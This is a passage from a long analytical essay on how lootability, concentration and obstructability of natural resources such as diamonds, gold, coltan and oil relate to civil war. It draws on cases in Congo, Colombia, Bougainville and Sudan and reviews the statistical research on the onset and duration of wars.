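| Gold | $3,442 per troy ounce | $110,700 | World Bank |
| Rough diamonds, world | $93.43 per carat | $467,000 | Kimberley Process |

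A person with a 30-kilogram pack could carry about $15 worth of oil or timber, $3.3 million worth of gold or $14 million worth of average rough diamonds. Liberia's official diamond production in 2025 weighed less than seven kilograms and was worth $8 million. The $14 million figure is only an average because rough diamonds have no internationally set price, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Diamond facts*. Congo's stones are worth about a twentieth of the world average, and Namibia's almost four times as much as the average.

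These prices per kilogram measure only how easy a resource is to transport. They don't show whether someone could mine it profitably with hand tools. For example, Liberia's diamonds, which come mainly from hand digging, averaged $234 a carat, while Botswana's, which come from industrial mines, averaged $128.

A low value per kilogram is also less of an obstacle when officials cooperate, because bulk mostly stops people who have to carry the goods themselves or avoid being seen. Le Billon points out that smugglers moved vast quantities of oil out of Iraq and logs out of Cambodia in the 1990s, with help from the authorities on both sides of the border. These smugglers had trucks and could use open roads.

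### Hiding the goods: coltan and gold

How easily people can hide a resource affects who gets the income from it. The best evidence comes from eastern Congo, where Sánchez de la Sierra compared gold with coltan, an ore used in electronics. Miners dig both by hand, so both are lootable by Ross's definition. Over the study period, coltan's world price averaged $136 a kilogram and gold's averaged $17,404. A miner might produce 20 kilograms of coltan in a day, and porters carry it out of the mine in bags of up to 75 kilograms. A day's gold weighs a few grams, and miners often carry it to the city by swallowing it.

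No government statistics existed for these places, so a team of ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites, year by year from 1995 to 2013. They spent a week in each village, where they trained local "history specialists", interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households in private, and then held a day-long meeting to compare the accounts.

Sánchez de la Sierra used two sudden changes in world demand to test whether armed groups changed their behavior more where the ground held the mineral whose price had risen. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, whose components needed coltan, and a rush by processing firms pushed the price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe place for their money. He compared each place with itself over time and controlled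 for whatever affected the whole region in a given year. He used American prices because armed groups could have influenced local ones.

When the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the mines. They blocked the road out, inspected porters' loads, taxed them in proportion to their size and provided protection. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of these activities by 0.16 standard deviations. The effect came from mines near airstrips, since coltan leaves the region by plane. When the price of gold rose, the groups settled instead in the villages where miners' families lived, on average ten hours' walk from the mine. A tax on gold leaving the mine would have collected almost nothing, so they sold permits to work at the mine and taxed the village food markets. Doubling the gold price raised the index for villages by 0.33 standard deviations, regardless of distance from an airstrip.

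Part of this pattern might instead reflect which armed groups were present. Militias and foreign-backed groups dominated during the coltan boom, while members of the new national army, acting for their own profit, did much of the taxing during the gold boom, and soldiers may prefer villages. Leaving the army out does weaken the effect of gold on where groups settled. But when Sánchez de la Sierra compared each armed organization with itself, the difference in taxation grew stronger. The same organizations introduced more complicated taxes in the villages and set up offices to collect them as the gold price rose, and they dismantled those offices as the coltan price rose. A change in which groups were present can't easily explain this. The data still rest on people's memories of events up to 20 years earlier, though the surveyors had several accounts to check against each other.

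Because gold is easy to hide, it is easier for the person who digs it to loot and harder for the group that controls the mine to tax. A small band that digs for itself benefits from this, but a militia that taxes other people's digging would do better with a bulky mineral. Ross's point about discipline is similar, because a commander whose soldiers can hide the proceeds faces the same problem as a militia taxing a gold mine.

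People may also be able to hide a product but not where it is produced. Snyder notes that opium and coca grow in open fields, where a government can find and destroy them, while methamphetamine is made in small, concealed laboratories. A ruler who can credibly threaten to destroy a crop can demand a share of the profits for leaving it alone.

### Legality

Legality is separate from lootability. Legalizing heroin would change who profits from poppies, but it would not make them easier to harvest. Le Billon combines legality with accessibility to get four categories. Drugs are illegal and lootable, river diamonds and onshore oil are legal and lootable, and offshore oil is legal and non-lootable. For the fourth category, illegal and non-lootable, he suggests uranium.

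He expects illegality to favor rebels, because a government that sells drugs risks its international standing and the aid that comes with it, and rebels usually have neither to lose. He expects legal goods to favor the government, because buyers should pay more to a recognized seller. Snyder observes that no state can run a Ministry of Cocaine, and that the United States stopped regimes in Panama and Bolivia when they tried to establish something like a public drug monopoly in the 1980s.

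But governments can use the law to get around this disadvantage. In 1990 Burma's military rulers let businesspeople declare assets of unexplained origin and pay a flat 25% tax on them. The tax raised $100 million, by one estimate that Snyder cites. Khun Sa, a drug lord under indictment in the United States, disbanded his private army in 1996 and invested in real estate, hotels and a motorway. The regime could offer traffickers a legal way to spend their money, which no rebel group could do, and it had little standing to lose because it was already an international outcast.

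A resource's legal status can also change while the resource itself stays the same. Since the Kimberley Process began certifying diamonds in 2003, stones that fund rebels have in effect been illegal. Le Billon still classed them as legal in his study of 45 attempts to end 26 wars by dealing with resources. Among lootable resources, revenue sharing had the best record for illegal ones, such as drugs, and sanctions had the best record for legal ones. He calls the results tentative, and the result for drugs comes mostly from ceasefires in Burma.

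### Technical and institutional appropriability

Burma's tax amnesty changed who got the drug money but nothing about opium itself. In the terms of Boschini and colleagues, it changed opium's institutional appropriability but not its technical appropriability, which comes from the resource itself. Lootability is a form of technical appropriability.

In Sierra Leone, the institutions controlling river diamonds changed while the tools needed to mine them, a shovel and sieve, stayed the same. According to Snyder, President Siaka Stevens ruled for 17 years on income from the diamonds, through arrangements in which the regime and private dealers shared the profits, and then retired peacefully. Under his successor, the arrangements broke down, the government ran short of money and rebels took the diamond fields.

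In their 2007 article Boschini and colleagues tested whether institutions make this kind of difference to economic growth. The idea is that the effect of a resource on growth equals

a + b × (quality of institutions)

where a is negative and b is positive. The resource slows growth where institutions are poor and speeds it up once their quality exceeds −a/b. They found this pattern for minerals, and both the harm and the benefit were larger for diamonds and precious metals.

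The pattern is narrower than it first appeared. *The Resource Curse and its Potential Reversal* (Boschini, Pettersson and Roine, 2012) separated primary exports into farm materials, food, fuels, and ores and metals, and tried different starting years and measures of institutions. Only ores and metals consistently showed the curse and its reversal, and only with one measure, a risk rating that reflects how governments behave rather than the rules that bind them. Results for fuels, which include oil, were not consistent across the tests.

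Technical appropriability is broader than lootability, since central control can make a resource easy for a government to capture. Copper from a deep mine is highly appropriable by that standard but hardly lootable.

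## Obstructability: what a few people can block

In *Oil, Drugs, and Diamonds*, Ross calls a resource obstructable if a few people with few weapons can easily block its transport, and relatively unobstructable if blocking it would take many soldiers and heavy equipment. The people who block transport gain whatever the owner or the government will give up to restart it.

### Physical form and location

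Obstructability depends on a resource's physical form and its location. Gems and drugs are hard to block because they are worth enough per kilogram to fly out, and a few people on the ground can do little to stop a plane. Most minerals leave by truck, and Ross considers these moderately obstructable because a small group can block a road for a while, but drivers may find another route. Oil from a remote inland field is easy to block because it has to flow through one long pipeline that no army can guard along its full length.

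Oil under the sea is much harder to block. It can go straight from the platform into a tanker without crossing anyone's land, and attackers need boats to get near it. This may partly explain why Lujala (2010) found that onshore oil production raises the risk of war and offshore production does not. Even so, in 2008 Nigerian militants reached Shell's Bonga field, about 120 kilometers out to sea, and forced Shell to stop production there for a time.

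Ross's ranking for obstructability is close to the reverse of his ranking for lootability. But it is based on how a good leaves the country, and an earlier part of the journey may be easier to block. Armed groups could stop eastern Congo's coltan on the road out of the mine, for instance, even though it leaves the country by plane.

Ross's sixth hypothesis is that obstructable resources make wars longer and more intense. For example, a rebel group too weak to capture a pipeline could live off payments from it, and so keep fighting when the group would otherwise have run out of money.

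### Colombia's pipelines

Ross gives the example of Colombia, where rebels bombed oil pipelines 98 times in 2000 and extorted an estimated $140 million a year. Amazon Watch's *Oil Rigged* describes the $140 million as ransoms and extortion payments together, so it doesn't measure what the rebels made from the bombings alone. In the 1980s, for instance, contractors for the German company Mannesmann reportedly paid about $4 million to free four engineers kidnapped by the ELN, the smaller of Colombia's two main guerrilla groups. Mannesmann was still building the pipeline, so there was no oil to block. The ransom helped the ELN rearm when it was close to collapse.

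The losses from blocked oil are easier to measure. The Caño Limón pipeline carries oil 477 miles from the Venezuelan border to the Caribbean. According to GAO's *Security Assistance* (2005), an audit for the US Congress, rebels attacked it 170 times in 2001. The attacks shut the pipeline for more than 200 days and cost Colombia about $500 million, or roughly $3 million per attack. The US Department of State (2002) put the loss at half a percent of Colombia's GDP.

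The United States then spent $99 million on helicopters, equipment and training for the Colombian army, mainly to protect the first 110 miles. Attacks fell to 41 in 2002 and 17 in 2004. The American program can't explain most of that drop, because its training began only in January 2003. Officials also pointed to stronger Colombian leadership and better coordination between soldiers, police and prosecutors. Between 1986 and 2001, prosecutors had arrested only three people for attacking the pipeline, but they prosecuted 597 from 2002 onward.

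The rebels also changed their targets. Of the 13 attacks in the first seven months of 2005, nine were in a neighboring department, where most soldiers had no American training. Other attacks hit the electricity supply to the oil field. These had cost $117 million in lost production between 2002 and July 2005. Ross's definition covers only the transport of the resource, but cutting off an input such as electricity also stops the oil, so it makes sense to count any flow on which the income depends.

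The problem has since returned. AKE Group, a risk consultancy, reports that pipeline attacks rose 333% as armed groups expanded during peace negotiations. It thinks the groups attack energy infrastructure partly to strengthen their position in the talks, so they may want political concessions as well as money.

### What an owner will pay

Someone who threatens to stop a flow can't demand an unlimited amount. The owner can pay, put up with the stoppages or prevent them, so the most it makes sense to pay is

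the smaller of L and P

where L is what the stoppages would cost in a year and P is what effective protection would cost. If stoppages would cost $100 million and protection costs $30 million, the ceiling is $30 million.

Protection rarely works completely. If the same $30 million prevents only 80% of the losses, the owner still loses $20 million, and the ceiling rises to $50 million. The ceiling applies to the total paid to everyone who could stop the flow. Both the FARC and the ELN attacked the Caño Limón pipeline, so a company that paid one of them could still have been attacked by the other.

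Who bears the loss also matters. The Nation's *War in Colombia's Oilfields* divides the 2001 losses into $425 million for the government and $75 million for Occidental, the American company that helped run the field, so Occidental would have had no financial reason to pay more than $75 million to avoid its losses. The government had more to lose, but it was at war with the people it would have been paying.

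Repair time, spare routes and stocks all affect L. Suppose a pipeline carries $1 million worth of oil a day, attackers stop it 20 times a year, and each repair takes five days. The pipeline then loses 100 days of deliveries a year, worth $100 million. The table shows how the ceiling changes if protection would still cost $30 million. It leaves out the cost of the improvements.

| Situation | Yearly loss from stoppages | Most the owner would pay |
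|---|---|---|
| Repairs take five days | $100 million | $30 million |
| Repairs take one day | $20 million | $20 million |
| A spare route carries 60% of the oil | $40 million | $30 million |
| Stocks cover the first three days | $40 million | $30 million |
| Spare route and stocks together | $0 | $0 |

The spare route saves $60 million of oil a year but doesn't lower the ceiling, because protection is still the cheaper way out. The stocks alone have the same result. Together they remove the threat. With the spare route open, only 40% of each day's oil is missing, so a stock that would have lasted three days lasts seven and a half, which is longer than the repair. (The owner also has to refill the stock before the next stoppage, which could be hard with 20 of them a year.)

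The length of a stoppage seems to matter greatly. Finance Colombia (2017) reports that attacks had disrupted the Caño Limón pipeline for 38 days since January 2017, with 893,000 barrels lost. The latest attack had halted the oil field for 15 days. At the field's usual 52,000 barrels a day, that is 780,000 barrels, nearly nine-tenths of the total. Losses over the other 23 days averaged fewer than 5,000 barrels a day, perhaps because the field could keep pumping into storage tanks.

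Lost sales can also overstate L, because oil that nobody pumps is still in the ground. If the owner sells $100 million worth of it a year late, and could have earned 10% on the money in the meantime, the delay costs only about $9 million. The cost is much higher if the wells and the pipeline already run at full capacity, since the owner may have to wait until the end of the field's life to sell the missing barrels.

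### How a hold-up became denial at Panguna

The ceiling shows only what an owner might be willing to pay. A deal also requires each side to trust the other to keep its promises, and the hold-up at the Panguna copper mine on Bougainville produced no deal because that trust was missing.

Regan's *Bougainville* traces the plan to attack the mine to a core group of seven or eight mineworkers, led by Francis Ona, who wanted a temporary closure that would force the company and the government to negotiate. Most other accounts say the young landowners who attacked the mine wanted to close it for good. Ona's group had reason to think a temporary closure might work. In 1980 landowners had briefly closed the mine with roadblocks, and the pressure helped them get a better compensation agreement that year. In May 1988 a roadblock and sit-in stopped operations for six hours, according to the Australian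 Parliament's *Outline History of the Bougainville Conflict*.

In April 1988, Ona and Perpetua Serero, another of the landowners' leaders, demanded 10 billion kina in compensation. They wrote that mining could continue if the company paid this, shared half its profits and came under local ownership within five years. The sum was almost six times the 1.75 billion kina in cash that the mine distributed between 1972 and 1989 to everyone with a claim on it, including the national government and the shareholders. The landowners had received 1.4% of that cash.

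Regan thinks the demand was never meant literally, and Ona soon accepted much less. On December 8, three days after an attack had cut the mine's power and closed it, Ona met government ministers. The deputy prime minister agreed to renegotiate the mining agreement and withdraw the police squads, and Ona agreed to let the mine reopen. But the government could not make its own police respect the deal. As the landowners' representatives left the signing, police arrested several of them, against the deputy prime minister's instructions. Ona felt betrayed, and negotiations stopped for months.

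The mine closed on May 15, 1989. By June it was losing 3 million Australian dollars a week, Barker reported at the time in *Saboteurs hurt big copper firm*. The country lost more than the company did, because the mine had provided 16% of its GDP since 1972, according to *The economic causes and consequences of the Bougainville crisis*. In November Ona rejected a package of benefits the government had offered in exchange for peace. The mine was still closed in 2016.

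Regan relies heavily on what participants told him, in many cases years later. By the time he wrote, Bougainville's autonomous government wanted to reopen the mine, so his informants may have had reasons to remember the founders as friendly to mining. He also cites a letter in which the local bishop said that Ona's main aim was to keep the mine closed and so punish the national government. An anthropologist reported the letter in early 1990, and it could still fit Regan's account if Ona's aims changed after the arrests and the violence that followed. The landowners' April 1988 demands for jobs, contracts and a share of profits support Regan's account, since only a working mine could provide them.

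If Regan is right, the same people stopped the Panguna mine first as a hold-up, to demand payment, and later as denial, to keep it closed. The ceiling matters only for the hold-up, because no payment will satisfy a group that wants the mine closed. Regan also calls Bougainville the only place in the world where violence by the local community has closed a large mine for the long term.

### Sudan, and repression in advance

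The American company Chevron found oil in southern Sudan but suspended its work in 1984, after rebels killed some of its employees. Sudan exported no crude until August 1999, when other companies finished a pipeline of about 1,600 kilometers to the Red Sea. Opponents of the government bombed the pipeline within weeks, but it was soon repaired and exports continued. The 1984 attack had a far larger effect because investors could still decide to stay away, whereas once they had paid for the pipeline, it was worth repairing.

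Ross points out that a government may repress people who live near an obstructable resource in advance, to keep them from interfering with it. The people most at risk are those along the route, whether or not they support the rebels. This is a second way an obstructable resource could make a war more intense, even if the rebels earn no money.

In Sudan, the army and allied militias drove tens of thousands of people out of the oil areas. It is hard to say how much of this was repression in advance, because the government was already fighting a civil war in the same region and would have attacked some of these communities anyway. The timing suggests oil mattered, since many of the expulsions happened as companies moved into new areas to explore or build.

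Repression may also create the threat it is supposed to prevent. Regan argues that the founders on Bougainville did not at first want secession, and that violence by the police and later the army let other leaders win support for it. A government that counts only the cost of soldiers when it works out P will therefore underestimate the cost of protection.

### Obstruction by a few and destruction by a state

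Ross counts a resource as obstructable only if a few people with few weapons can block it. A resource that only an army or a missile force could block does not qualify, however much damage the attack would do. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they left Kuwait in 1991, but this took an army that had occupied the country. The same test applies to strikes on data centers in the Gulf.

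Some blockades also take more than a few people. In May 1990 Papua New Guinea's government imposed a selective embargo on goods and services to Bougainville, which the rebels then controlled. Cutting off the island's supplies took the resources of a state, although seven or eight people had been able to plan how to stop the mine.

Obstruction by a few people is worth distinguishing from destruction by a state. A state with enough missiles can destroy almost anything that stays in one place, including an offshore platform. If that counted as obstruction, offshore oil and an inland pipeline would look equally easy to block, and obstructability could no longer explain why rebels have made so much more trouble for inland pipelines than for offshore oil.

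The hold-up calculation also changes when the attacker is a state. A rebel group that wants money has to ask for less than the owner would spend on guards. Guards are little use against missiles, so protection (P) may mean air defense, which few companies could buy. The attacking state may also want a change of policy, which no company can grant.

The boundary between obstructable and unobstructable resources can move. Ross gives no number for "few", and cheap drones now let small groups do damage that once required an air force. An oil platform that was safe from a few people with rifles may be vulnerable if they have drones, even though the oil and its location haven't changed.

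## What the statistical evidence supports

If lootability, concentration and obstructability affect civil war, countries whose resources differ in these properties should also differ in their civil wars. Researchers test this separately for onset (whether a war starts) and duration (how long it lasts). A few have also studied severity (how many people are killed in combat).

Most of these studies use the type of resource as a stand-in for the criteria instead of measuring them directly. River diamonds represent lootable resources, and oil represents capital-intensive ones. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, warn that other differences between the types could explain the results. Oil, for example, brings in far more money than river diamonds.

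### Diamonds and the start of wars

The two best-known comparisons of primary and secondary diamonds have conflicting results. Diamonds should give the cleanest test of lootability, since the two types differ mainly in how people mine them.

Lujala and colleagues recorded only whether a country produced each type of diamond. Countries with secondary (river) diamonds had a higher risk of ethnic war, though not of other wars, and countries with primary diamonds had a lower risk of ethnic war. Ross's definition of lootability fits these results fairly well, except that it doesn't explain why river diamonds should fund only ethnic rebels.

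In *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War*, Ross (2006) replaced the yes-or-no measure with the dollar value of diamonds produced per person. His data cover 5,436 country-years (one country in one year) between 1960 and 1999, in which about 90 civil wars began. Researchers disagree about what counts as a civil war, so he ran the test with nine measures of onset, each time controlling for ten other factors such as income and mountainous terrain. Primary diamonds predicted onset in eight of the nine tests. Secondary diamonds predicted it only in the ninth, which covered separatist wars, and none of the separatist regions had diamonds.

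Ross's measure does not separate the two types of diamonds well, which weakens the apparent finding that primary diamonds, which rebels can't dig, are the dangerous ones. He knew how much each country produced in total and which types it produced, but not how much of each, so he used the total for both types when a country had both. The Democratic Republic of the Congo produced $374 worth of diamonds per person in 1977, when a war began there, and it counts as having produced that amount of each type. All seven wars that Ross lists for significant producers of primary diamonds began in countries that also had secondary diamonds, which the rebels may have been able to dig.

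Seven wars is also a very small sample. Four were in Congo, and the result for primary diamonds is not statistically significant without Congo. After 1985 secondary diamonds seem to matter more, because wars began in Liberia, Sierra Leone, Angola and the Central African Republic, none of which produced primary diamonds. Ross urges great caution about generalizing.

The effects are modest. Ross estimates that diamonds worth $170 per person, about Namibia's level in the late 1990s, raise a typical country's yearly risk of war from 0.91% to 0.98%. *The spoils of nature* (Lujala 2010) found a 40% higher risk in countries that produce secondary diamonds, which would raise 0.91% to about 1.3%.

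### What happens when prices change

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using changes in world prices. Most producers are too small to move the world price, so a researcher can compare the same place in years of high and low prices. This comparison removes the effect of anything constant about the place, such as its terrain.

In *Diamonds and violence in Africa* (2011), Rigterink used geological data to predict how rich 48 African countries were in primary and secondary diamonds. When the diamond price rose, violence increased in countries rich in primary diamonds, but she found no significant effect for secondary diamonds. The result for primary diamonds did not hold when she controlled for other resources.

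Rigterink's later article, *Diamonds, rebel's and farmer's best friend* (2019), reversed her earlier finding. Using a new geological measure, she found no effect for primary diamonds and two opposite effects for secondary diamonds. A higher price reduced the intensity of conflict in diamond-rich countries as a whole but increased it in the diamond-rich regions within them. Her explanation is that when digging pays better, people give up more by joining a rebel group, so there is less fighting overall. But the diamond fields are also worth more to looters, so the remaining fighting concentrates there.

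Both effects follow from Ross's definition. A resource that unskilled people can extract also gives them work. Lootability may therefore be a better predictor of where people fight than of how much they fight.

Blair and colleagues combined the price studies for all commodities in a meta-analysis published in 2021. The figures here are from the 2020 draft. They started with 3,346 possible studies and kept the 46 that used price changes largely outside the producers' control. They could put the results of 37 of these, with 88 estimates in all, on a common scale. On that scale, an effect of 0.01 means that conflict rises by 0.01 standard deviations when the price rises by one standard deviation. In the table, p is the chance of an estimate at least that far from zero if prices had no effect.

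| Resource | Estimates | Average effect, weighted by precision | Average effect, assuming true effects vary between studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 (p < 0.001) | −0.009 (p = 0.165) |
| Minerals dug by hand | 16 | 0.004 (p = 0.027) | 0.004 (p = 0.071) |
| Industrially mined minerals | 4 | 0.000 (p = 0.896) | 0.003 (p = 0.402) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | 0.010 (p = 0.001) | 0.010 (p = 0.001) |
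| Several types together | 10 | 0.004 (p = 0.592) | 0.006 (p = 0.726) |
| All, with each type weighted equally | 88 | −0.001 (p = 0.619) | 0.004 (p = 0.223) |

These small numbers can matter in practice. Blair and colleagues calculate that, by their farm estimate, the 190% rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 implies a 55% fall in attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia.

Minerals dug by hand are the most direct test of lootability. A higher price should reduce conflict by creating work and increase it by making looting more profitable. The estimated effect is a small increase in conflict, which suggests that the effect of looting is slightly stronger than the effect of work. Industrially mined minerals show no effect, which is also consistent with lootability, though this result depends on only four estimates.

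Oil fits less well, because Ross counts it as unlootable, yet its effect is two and a half times that of hand-dug minerals. Blair and colleagues argue mainly that oil is capital-intensive, so a higher price makes it more worth fighting over without creating many jobs. That doesn't explain why industrial mines, which are also capital-intensive, show no effect. Blair and colleagues suggest that rebels may find it easier to profit from oil, by attacking pipelines, than to work a commercial mine. If so, the oil result is indirect evidence for obstructability, but the data can't separate the effect of pipelines from that of oil's other unusual features.

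### Contraband and long wars

The evidence on how long civil wars last looks stronger at first. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (Fearon 2004) covers 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. In 17 of them, the rebels relied heavily on income from contraband such as opium, diamonds or coca. Twenty-five of the wars had not ended, so the statistical model treats the length of an unfinished war as a minimum.

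Wars involving contraband lasted about 2.6 times as long as other wars, controlling for four other factors, such as whether the war grew out of a coup. The model predicts an average of 25 years for a war with contraband but none of the other four factors, compared with 10 years for a war with none of the five. The 95% confidence interval for the 25-year prediction is wide, from 13 to 50 years.

Fearon found these factors by sorting the wars by length and looking for patterns. He admits that he should have set aside a third or half of the cases at random to test the patterns on wars he had not used to find them. Because he did not, some of the effect could be a coincidence in this set of wars. He also decided which rebels relied on contraband by reading histories written after the fact, and long wars may have left more evidence about how the rebels paid for them.

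Ross repeated Fearon's test and found that the link between contraband and longer wars was robust, hardly changing when he dropped the three longest contraband wars, in Burma, Colombia and India. But he doubted that contraband made the wars last longer. Rebels had been fighting for four years in Afghanistan, ten in Angola and almost twenty in Colombia before they sold much contraband. If rebels usually take ten years to build up a trade, a war that ends after three will rarely count as a contraband war, so contraband wars will tend to be longer even if the money does nothing to prolong them.

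Ross also tested total national production of oil, gas and diamonds, and found no link to how long wars lasted. But in 2005 the political scientist Macartan Humphreys found, as Ross reports, that diamond wealth shortened wars by helping one side or the other to win. These findings can be reconciled, because national production doesn't show who gets the money. Diamonds may help a stronger side win sooner or a weaker side hold out. Le Billon's finding that governments more easily defeated rebels who lived off diamonds also fits Humphreys's result.

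### Where the resource lies

A national total also doesn't show whether a deposit is near the fighting. Lujala mapped gemstones, oil and gas around the world and checked which deposits lay inside conflict zones. Wars lasted twice as long when the conflict zone contained these deposits. Resources measured across the whole country had no effect on duration, so they probably mattered because rebels could get at them.

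Oil and gas lengthened wars even where nobody was producing any. Rebels can't sell oil that is still underground, but they may fight for the income it could bring later, or sell the rights to it in advance. Ross calls such sales "booty futures", but Fearon points out that only one rebel group in Ross's 13 most likely cases, in the Republic of the Congo in 1997, sold future rights to oil to pay its start-up costs.

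Long wars may also spread, which would make them more likely than short ones to reach a deposit. The conflict zone would then contain resources because the war lasted. Lujala's result for unused oil doesn't rule this out.

Location also matters for severity. Lujala (2009), in *Deadly Combat over Natural Resources*, found that gemstone mining and oil inside the conflict zone made wars deadlier, and that secessionist wars in oil and gas regions were the deadliest. Wars with drug crops in the conflict zone were less severe. Gemstones and drugs are both lootable, so lootability alone can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a government gains revenue by recapturing a gem field but can't openly tax a coca field.

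None of this evidence tests the effect of concentration. River diamonds, which are spread out, and oil fields, which are concentrated, both lengthened wars when they lay inside the conflict zone.

Ross's 2006 article comes closer to testing Le Billon's typology, which predicts struggles for control of the state over point resources near the center and secession over those far away. Onshore fuel (oil, gas and coal) predicted both kinds of war. Offshore fuel, which Le Billon can count as near, predicted wars for control of the national government but not separatist wars. This roughly fits the typology, but it needs some caution because 46 countries produced fuel both onshore and offshore, and Ross had to count all of their fuel income in both categories. Lujala, who recorded only whether a country produced oil, found no effect of offshore production on the outbreak of war.

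Ross adds that in 13 of 22 separatist wars in petroleum-producing countries, the separatist region had some of the petroleum. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in seven of the 13, the whole country's fuel rents came to less than $20 per person, and Ross doesn't report how many regions had oil but no separatist war.

Ross estimates that $1,000 of oil rent per person, about the level of Venezuela or Gabon, raises the yearly risk of war from 0.92% to 1.8%. If the oil also makes the country $1,000 per person richer, the risk rises only to 1.32%, since richer countries have fewer wars. The result for onshore fuel is no longer statistically significant without Iran's two wars, in 1978 and 1979.

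Some separate evidence suggests that distance matters. *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (Buhaug, Gates and Lujala, 2009) found that civil wars lasted longer when the rebels operated near a remote international border. But a remote border helps rebels hide whether or not there is a valuable resource nearby.

### Smuggling compared with extortion

The question for obstructability is whether rebels who can stop a flow and demand payment fight longer. *Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration* (Conrad, Greene and colleagues, 2019) is the closest test, because it records how rebels made money as well as whether they did. Its data cover 195 conflicts between 1990 and 2009, year by year. It separates smuggling, where a group secretly moved goods or protected people who did, from extortion, where a group used violence or threats to earn money from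 production, for instance by forcing people to dig or charging a company for protection.

Conflicts lasted 5.7 years on average when rebels earned money from resources and 2.9 years when they did not. Tested separately, smuggling and extortion were each associated with longer conflicts. When Conrad and colleagues tested them together, smuggling reduced the chance that a conflict would end in a given year by about 41%, while the effect of extortion was no longer significant. They argue that smugglers can change routes or goods when the army comes, but a group that depends on a mine for money has to stay near it, so the army knows where to look.

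The estimate for extortion is a 22% lower chance of a conflict ending, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% lower to 20% higher. This result isn't statistically significant, but a real effect is still possible. The interval includes the 41% reduction estimated for smuggling, so the data don't show that extortion matters less than smuggling. In a further test, extortion of minerals lengthened conflicts, while extortion of oil had no consistent effect.

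Conrad and colleagues also considered whether long wars lead groups to smuggle. They argue that if this explained their result, extortion should predict duration too, since groups that survive longer do more of both, but only smuggling reliably does. They got the same result when they compared smuggling groups with similar groups that did not smuggle. This evidence addresses the problem better than Fearon's data can. However, smuggling networks might take longer to build than protection rackets, in which case smuggling would be more common in long wars even if it did not prolong them.

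More fundamentally, the comparison doesn't isolate obstructability, because extortion here covers any income that rebels force out of production. That includes income from the diamond fields of Sierra Leone and Angola, which are lootable and hard to block, as well as the payments that Colombia's ELN got from oil companies. A test of Ross's idea would have to compare resources that a few people can block with resources they can't.

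### Does war create the dependence?

Much of the early evidence used resource exports as a share of GDP, and war itself can raise that share. Suppose a country has a GDP of 100, of which 20 comes from exported minerals. As war approaches, factory owners move production worth 30 abroad, but the mines can't move. GDP falls to 70 and the mineral share rises from 20% to 29%, even though mineral output hasn't changed.

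When Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2009) used instrumental variables, a method meant to isolate the part of resource dependence that war did not cause, dependence no longer predicted conflict. Conflict instead seemed to increase dependence. Countries with abundant resources had a lower risk of war.

Reverse causation is a serious objection to studies that use resources' share of exports, because war can drive out factories and so raise that share. To address this, Ross measured resources per person, which the loss of factories doesn't affect, and still found that onshore fuel raised the risk of war. The objection is weaker still against studies of prices, since war in a small producer can hardly change the world price.

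Collier and Hoeffler had to drop 27 of their 79 war starts because other information about the countries was missing. In a 2005 reanalysis, Fearon divided their data into single years instead of five-year periods, which let him include 16 of the 27. Commodity exports then no longer significantly predicted war. He also found almost no sign that the risk of war falls again at high levels of exports.

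Fearon thinks that oil still matters, but mainly because governments with oil money have less reason to build a competent administration, and because oil makes control of the state a bigger prize. Lujala, however, found that only onshore oil was linked to the onset of war. Onshore and offshore oil should have much the same effect on a government, so this difference suggests that rebels' access matters. Ross's results weaken that argument, because they link offshore fuel to wars over control of the national government. Both explanations could be partly right.

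### Snyder's argument about institutions

Snyder also objects that Sierra Leone had the same river diamonds in peace and in war. He thinks the outcome depends on what he calls institutions of extraction, the arrangements that determine who gets the income.

He distinguishes four possibilities. Under public extraction the ruler takes everything, as with many state oil companies. Under private extraction miners or traders keep everything, and under joint extraction the two sides share. The fourth possibility is no extraction. Rulers prefer public extraction, then joint, then none, and like private extraction least because it can make their rivals rich. Private operators prefer private extraction, then joint, then none, then public.

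Rulers can't monopolize a lootable resource, so the best they can get is joint extraction. Joint extraction helped keep Sierra Leone stable until the arrangement broke down.

This could explain why the average effects in the cross-country studies are so weak. Suppose the normal yearly risk of war is 2%. If lootable wealth lowers it to 1% where sharing works and raises it to 3% where sharing has broken down, and half of the countries are in each group, the average effect is zero. A regression that left out institutions would show no effect, even though lootability changed the risk by half in both groups.

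The argument's weakness is that it is hard to tell whether sharing has broken down without looking at whether war followed. Snyder developed it using Sierra Leone and Burma, which he chose for their contrasting histories. For a fair test, someone would have to code the sharing arrangements in many countries before checking which had wars. Even if Snyder is right, lootability still matters, because his theory uses it to explain why rulers have to share.

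### How well each criterion holds up

The evidence on lootability is mixed. Wars last longer when rebels sell contraband or smuggle. Ross found this link robust, as did Conrad and colleagues, but it is unclear how much this trade prolongs wars and how much long wars lead rebels to take it up. The evidence that lootable resources start wars is weaker. It depends on a few diamond producers and on price effects that are small and partly offset by the work that lootable resources provide.

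Concentration has barely been tested as a cause of war, although evidence from Isham and colleagues suggests that it helps governments capture rents. Location has much better support. Lujala found that deposits inside the conflict zone had effects on both the duration and severity of conflict, but she did not find these effects for national totals. Blair and colleagues mention one study that bears more directly on concentration, in which higher banana prices increased conflict only where large plantations, rather than smallholders, grew the crop. Plantations are more concentrated than small farms, but they also use more capital, so even this study doesn't isolate the effect of geographic concentration.

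*Do Natural Resources Really Cause Civil Conflict?* (Denly, Findley and colleagues, 2022) introduced a better dataset, which locates 197 resources within countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Europe. With locations and values, a researcher could measure the geographic concentration of each country's resources with a Herfindahl index before looking at its wars.

Researchers have also barely tested obstructability. Colombia and Bougainville show that a few people can stop the flow of a valuable resource, but none of these studies measures how easy each resource is to obstruct. That would require data on each route's length, alternatives and repair time, including for routes that nobody has attacked.

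## Turning the three criteria into scores

Comparing a diamond field with a data center requires deciding what counts as low or high on each criterion. Researchers have turned parts of the criteria into data, mostly to test theories of civil war, but none of the datasets described here has a variable for obstructability.

### Existing codings

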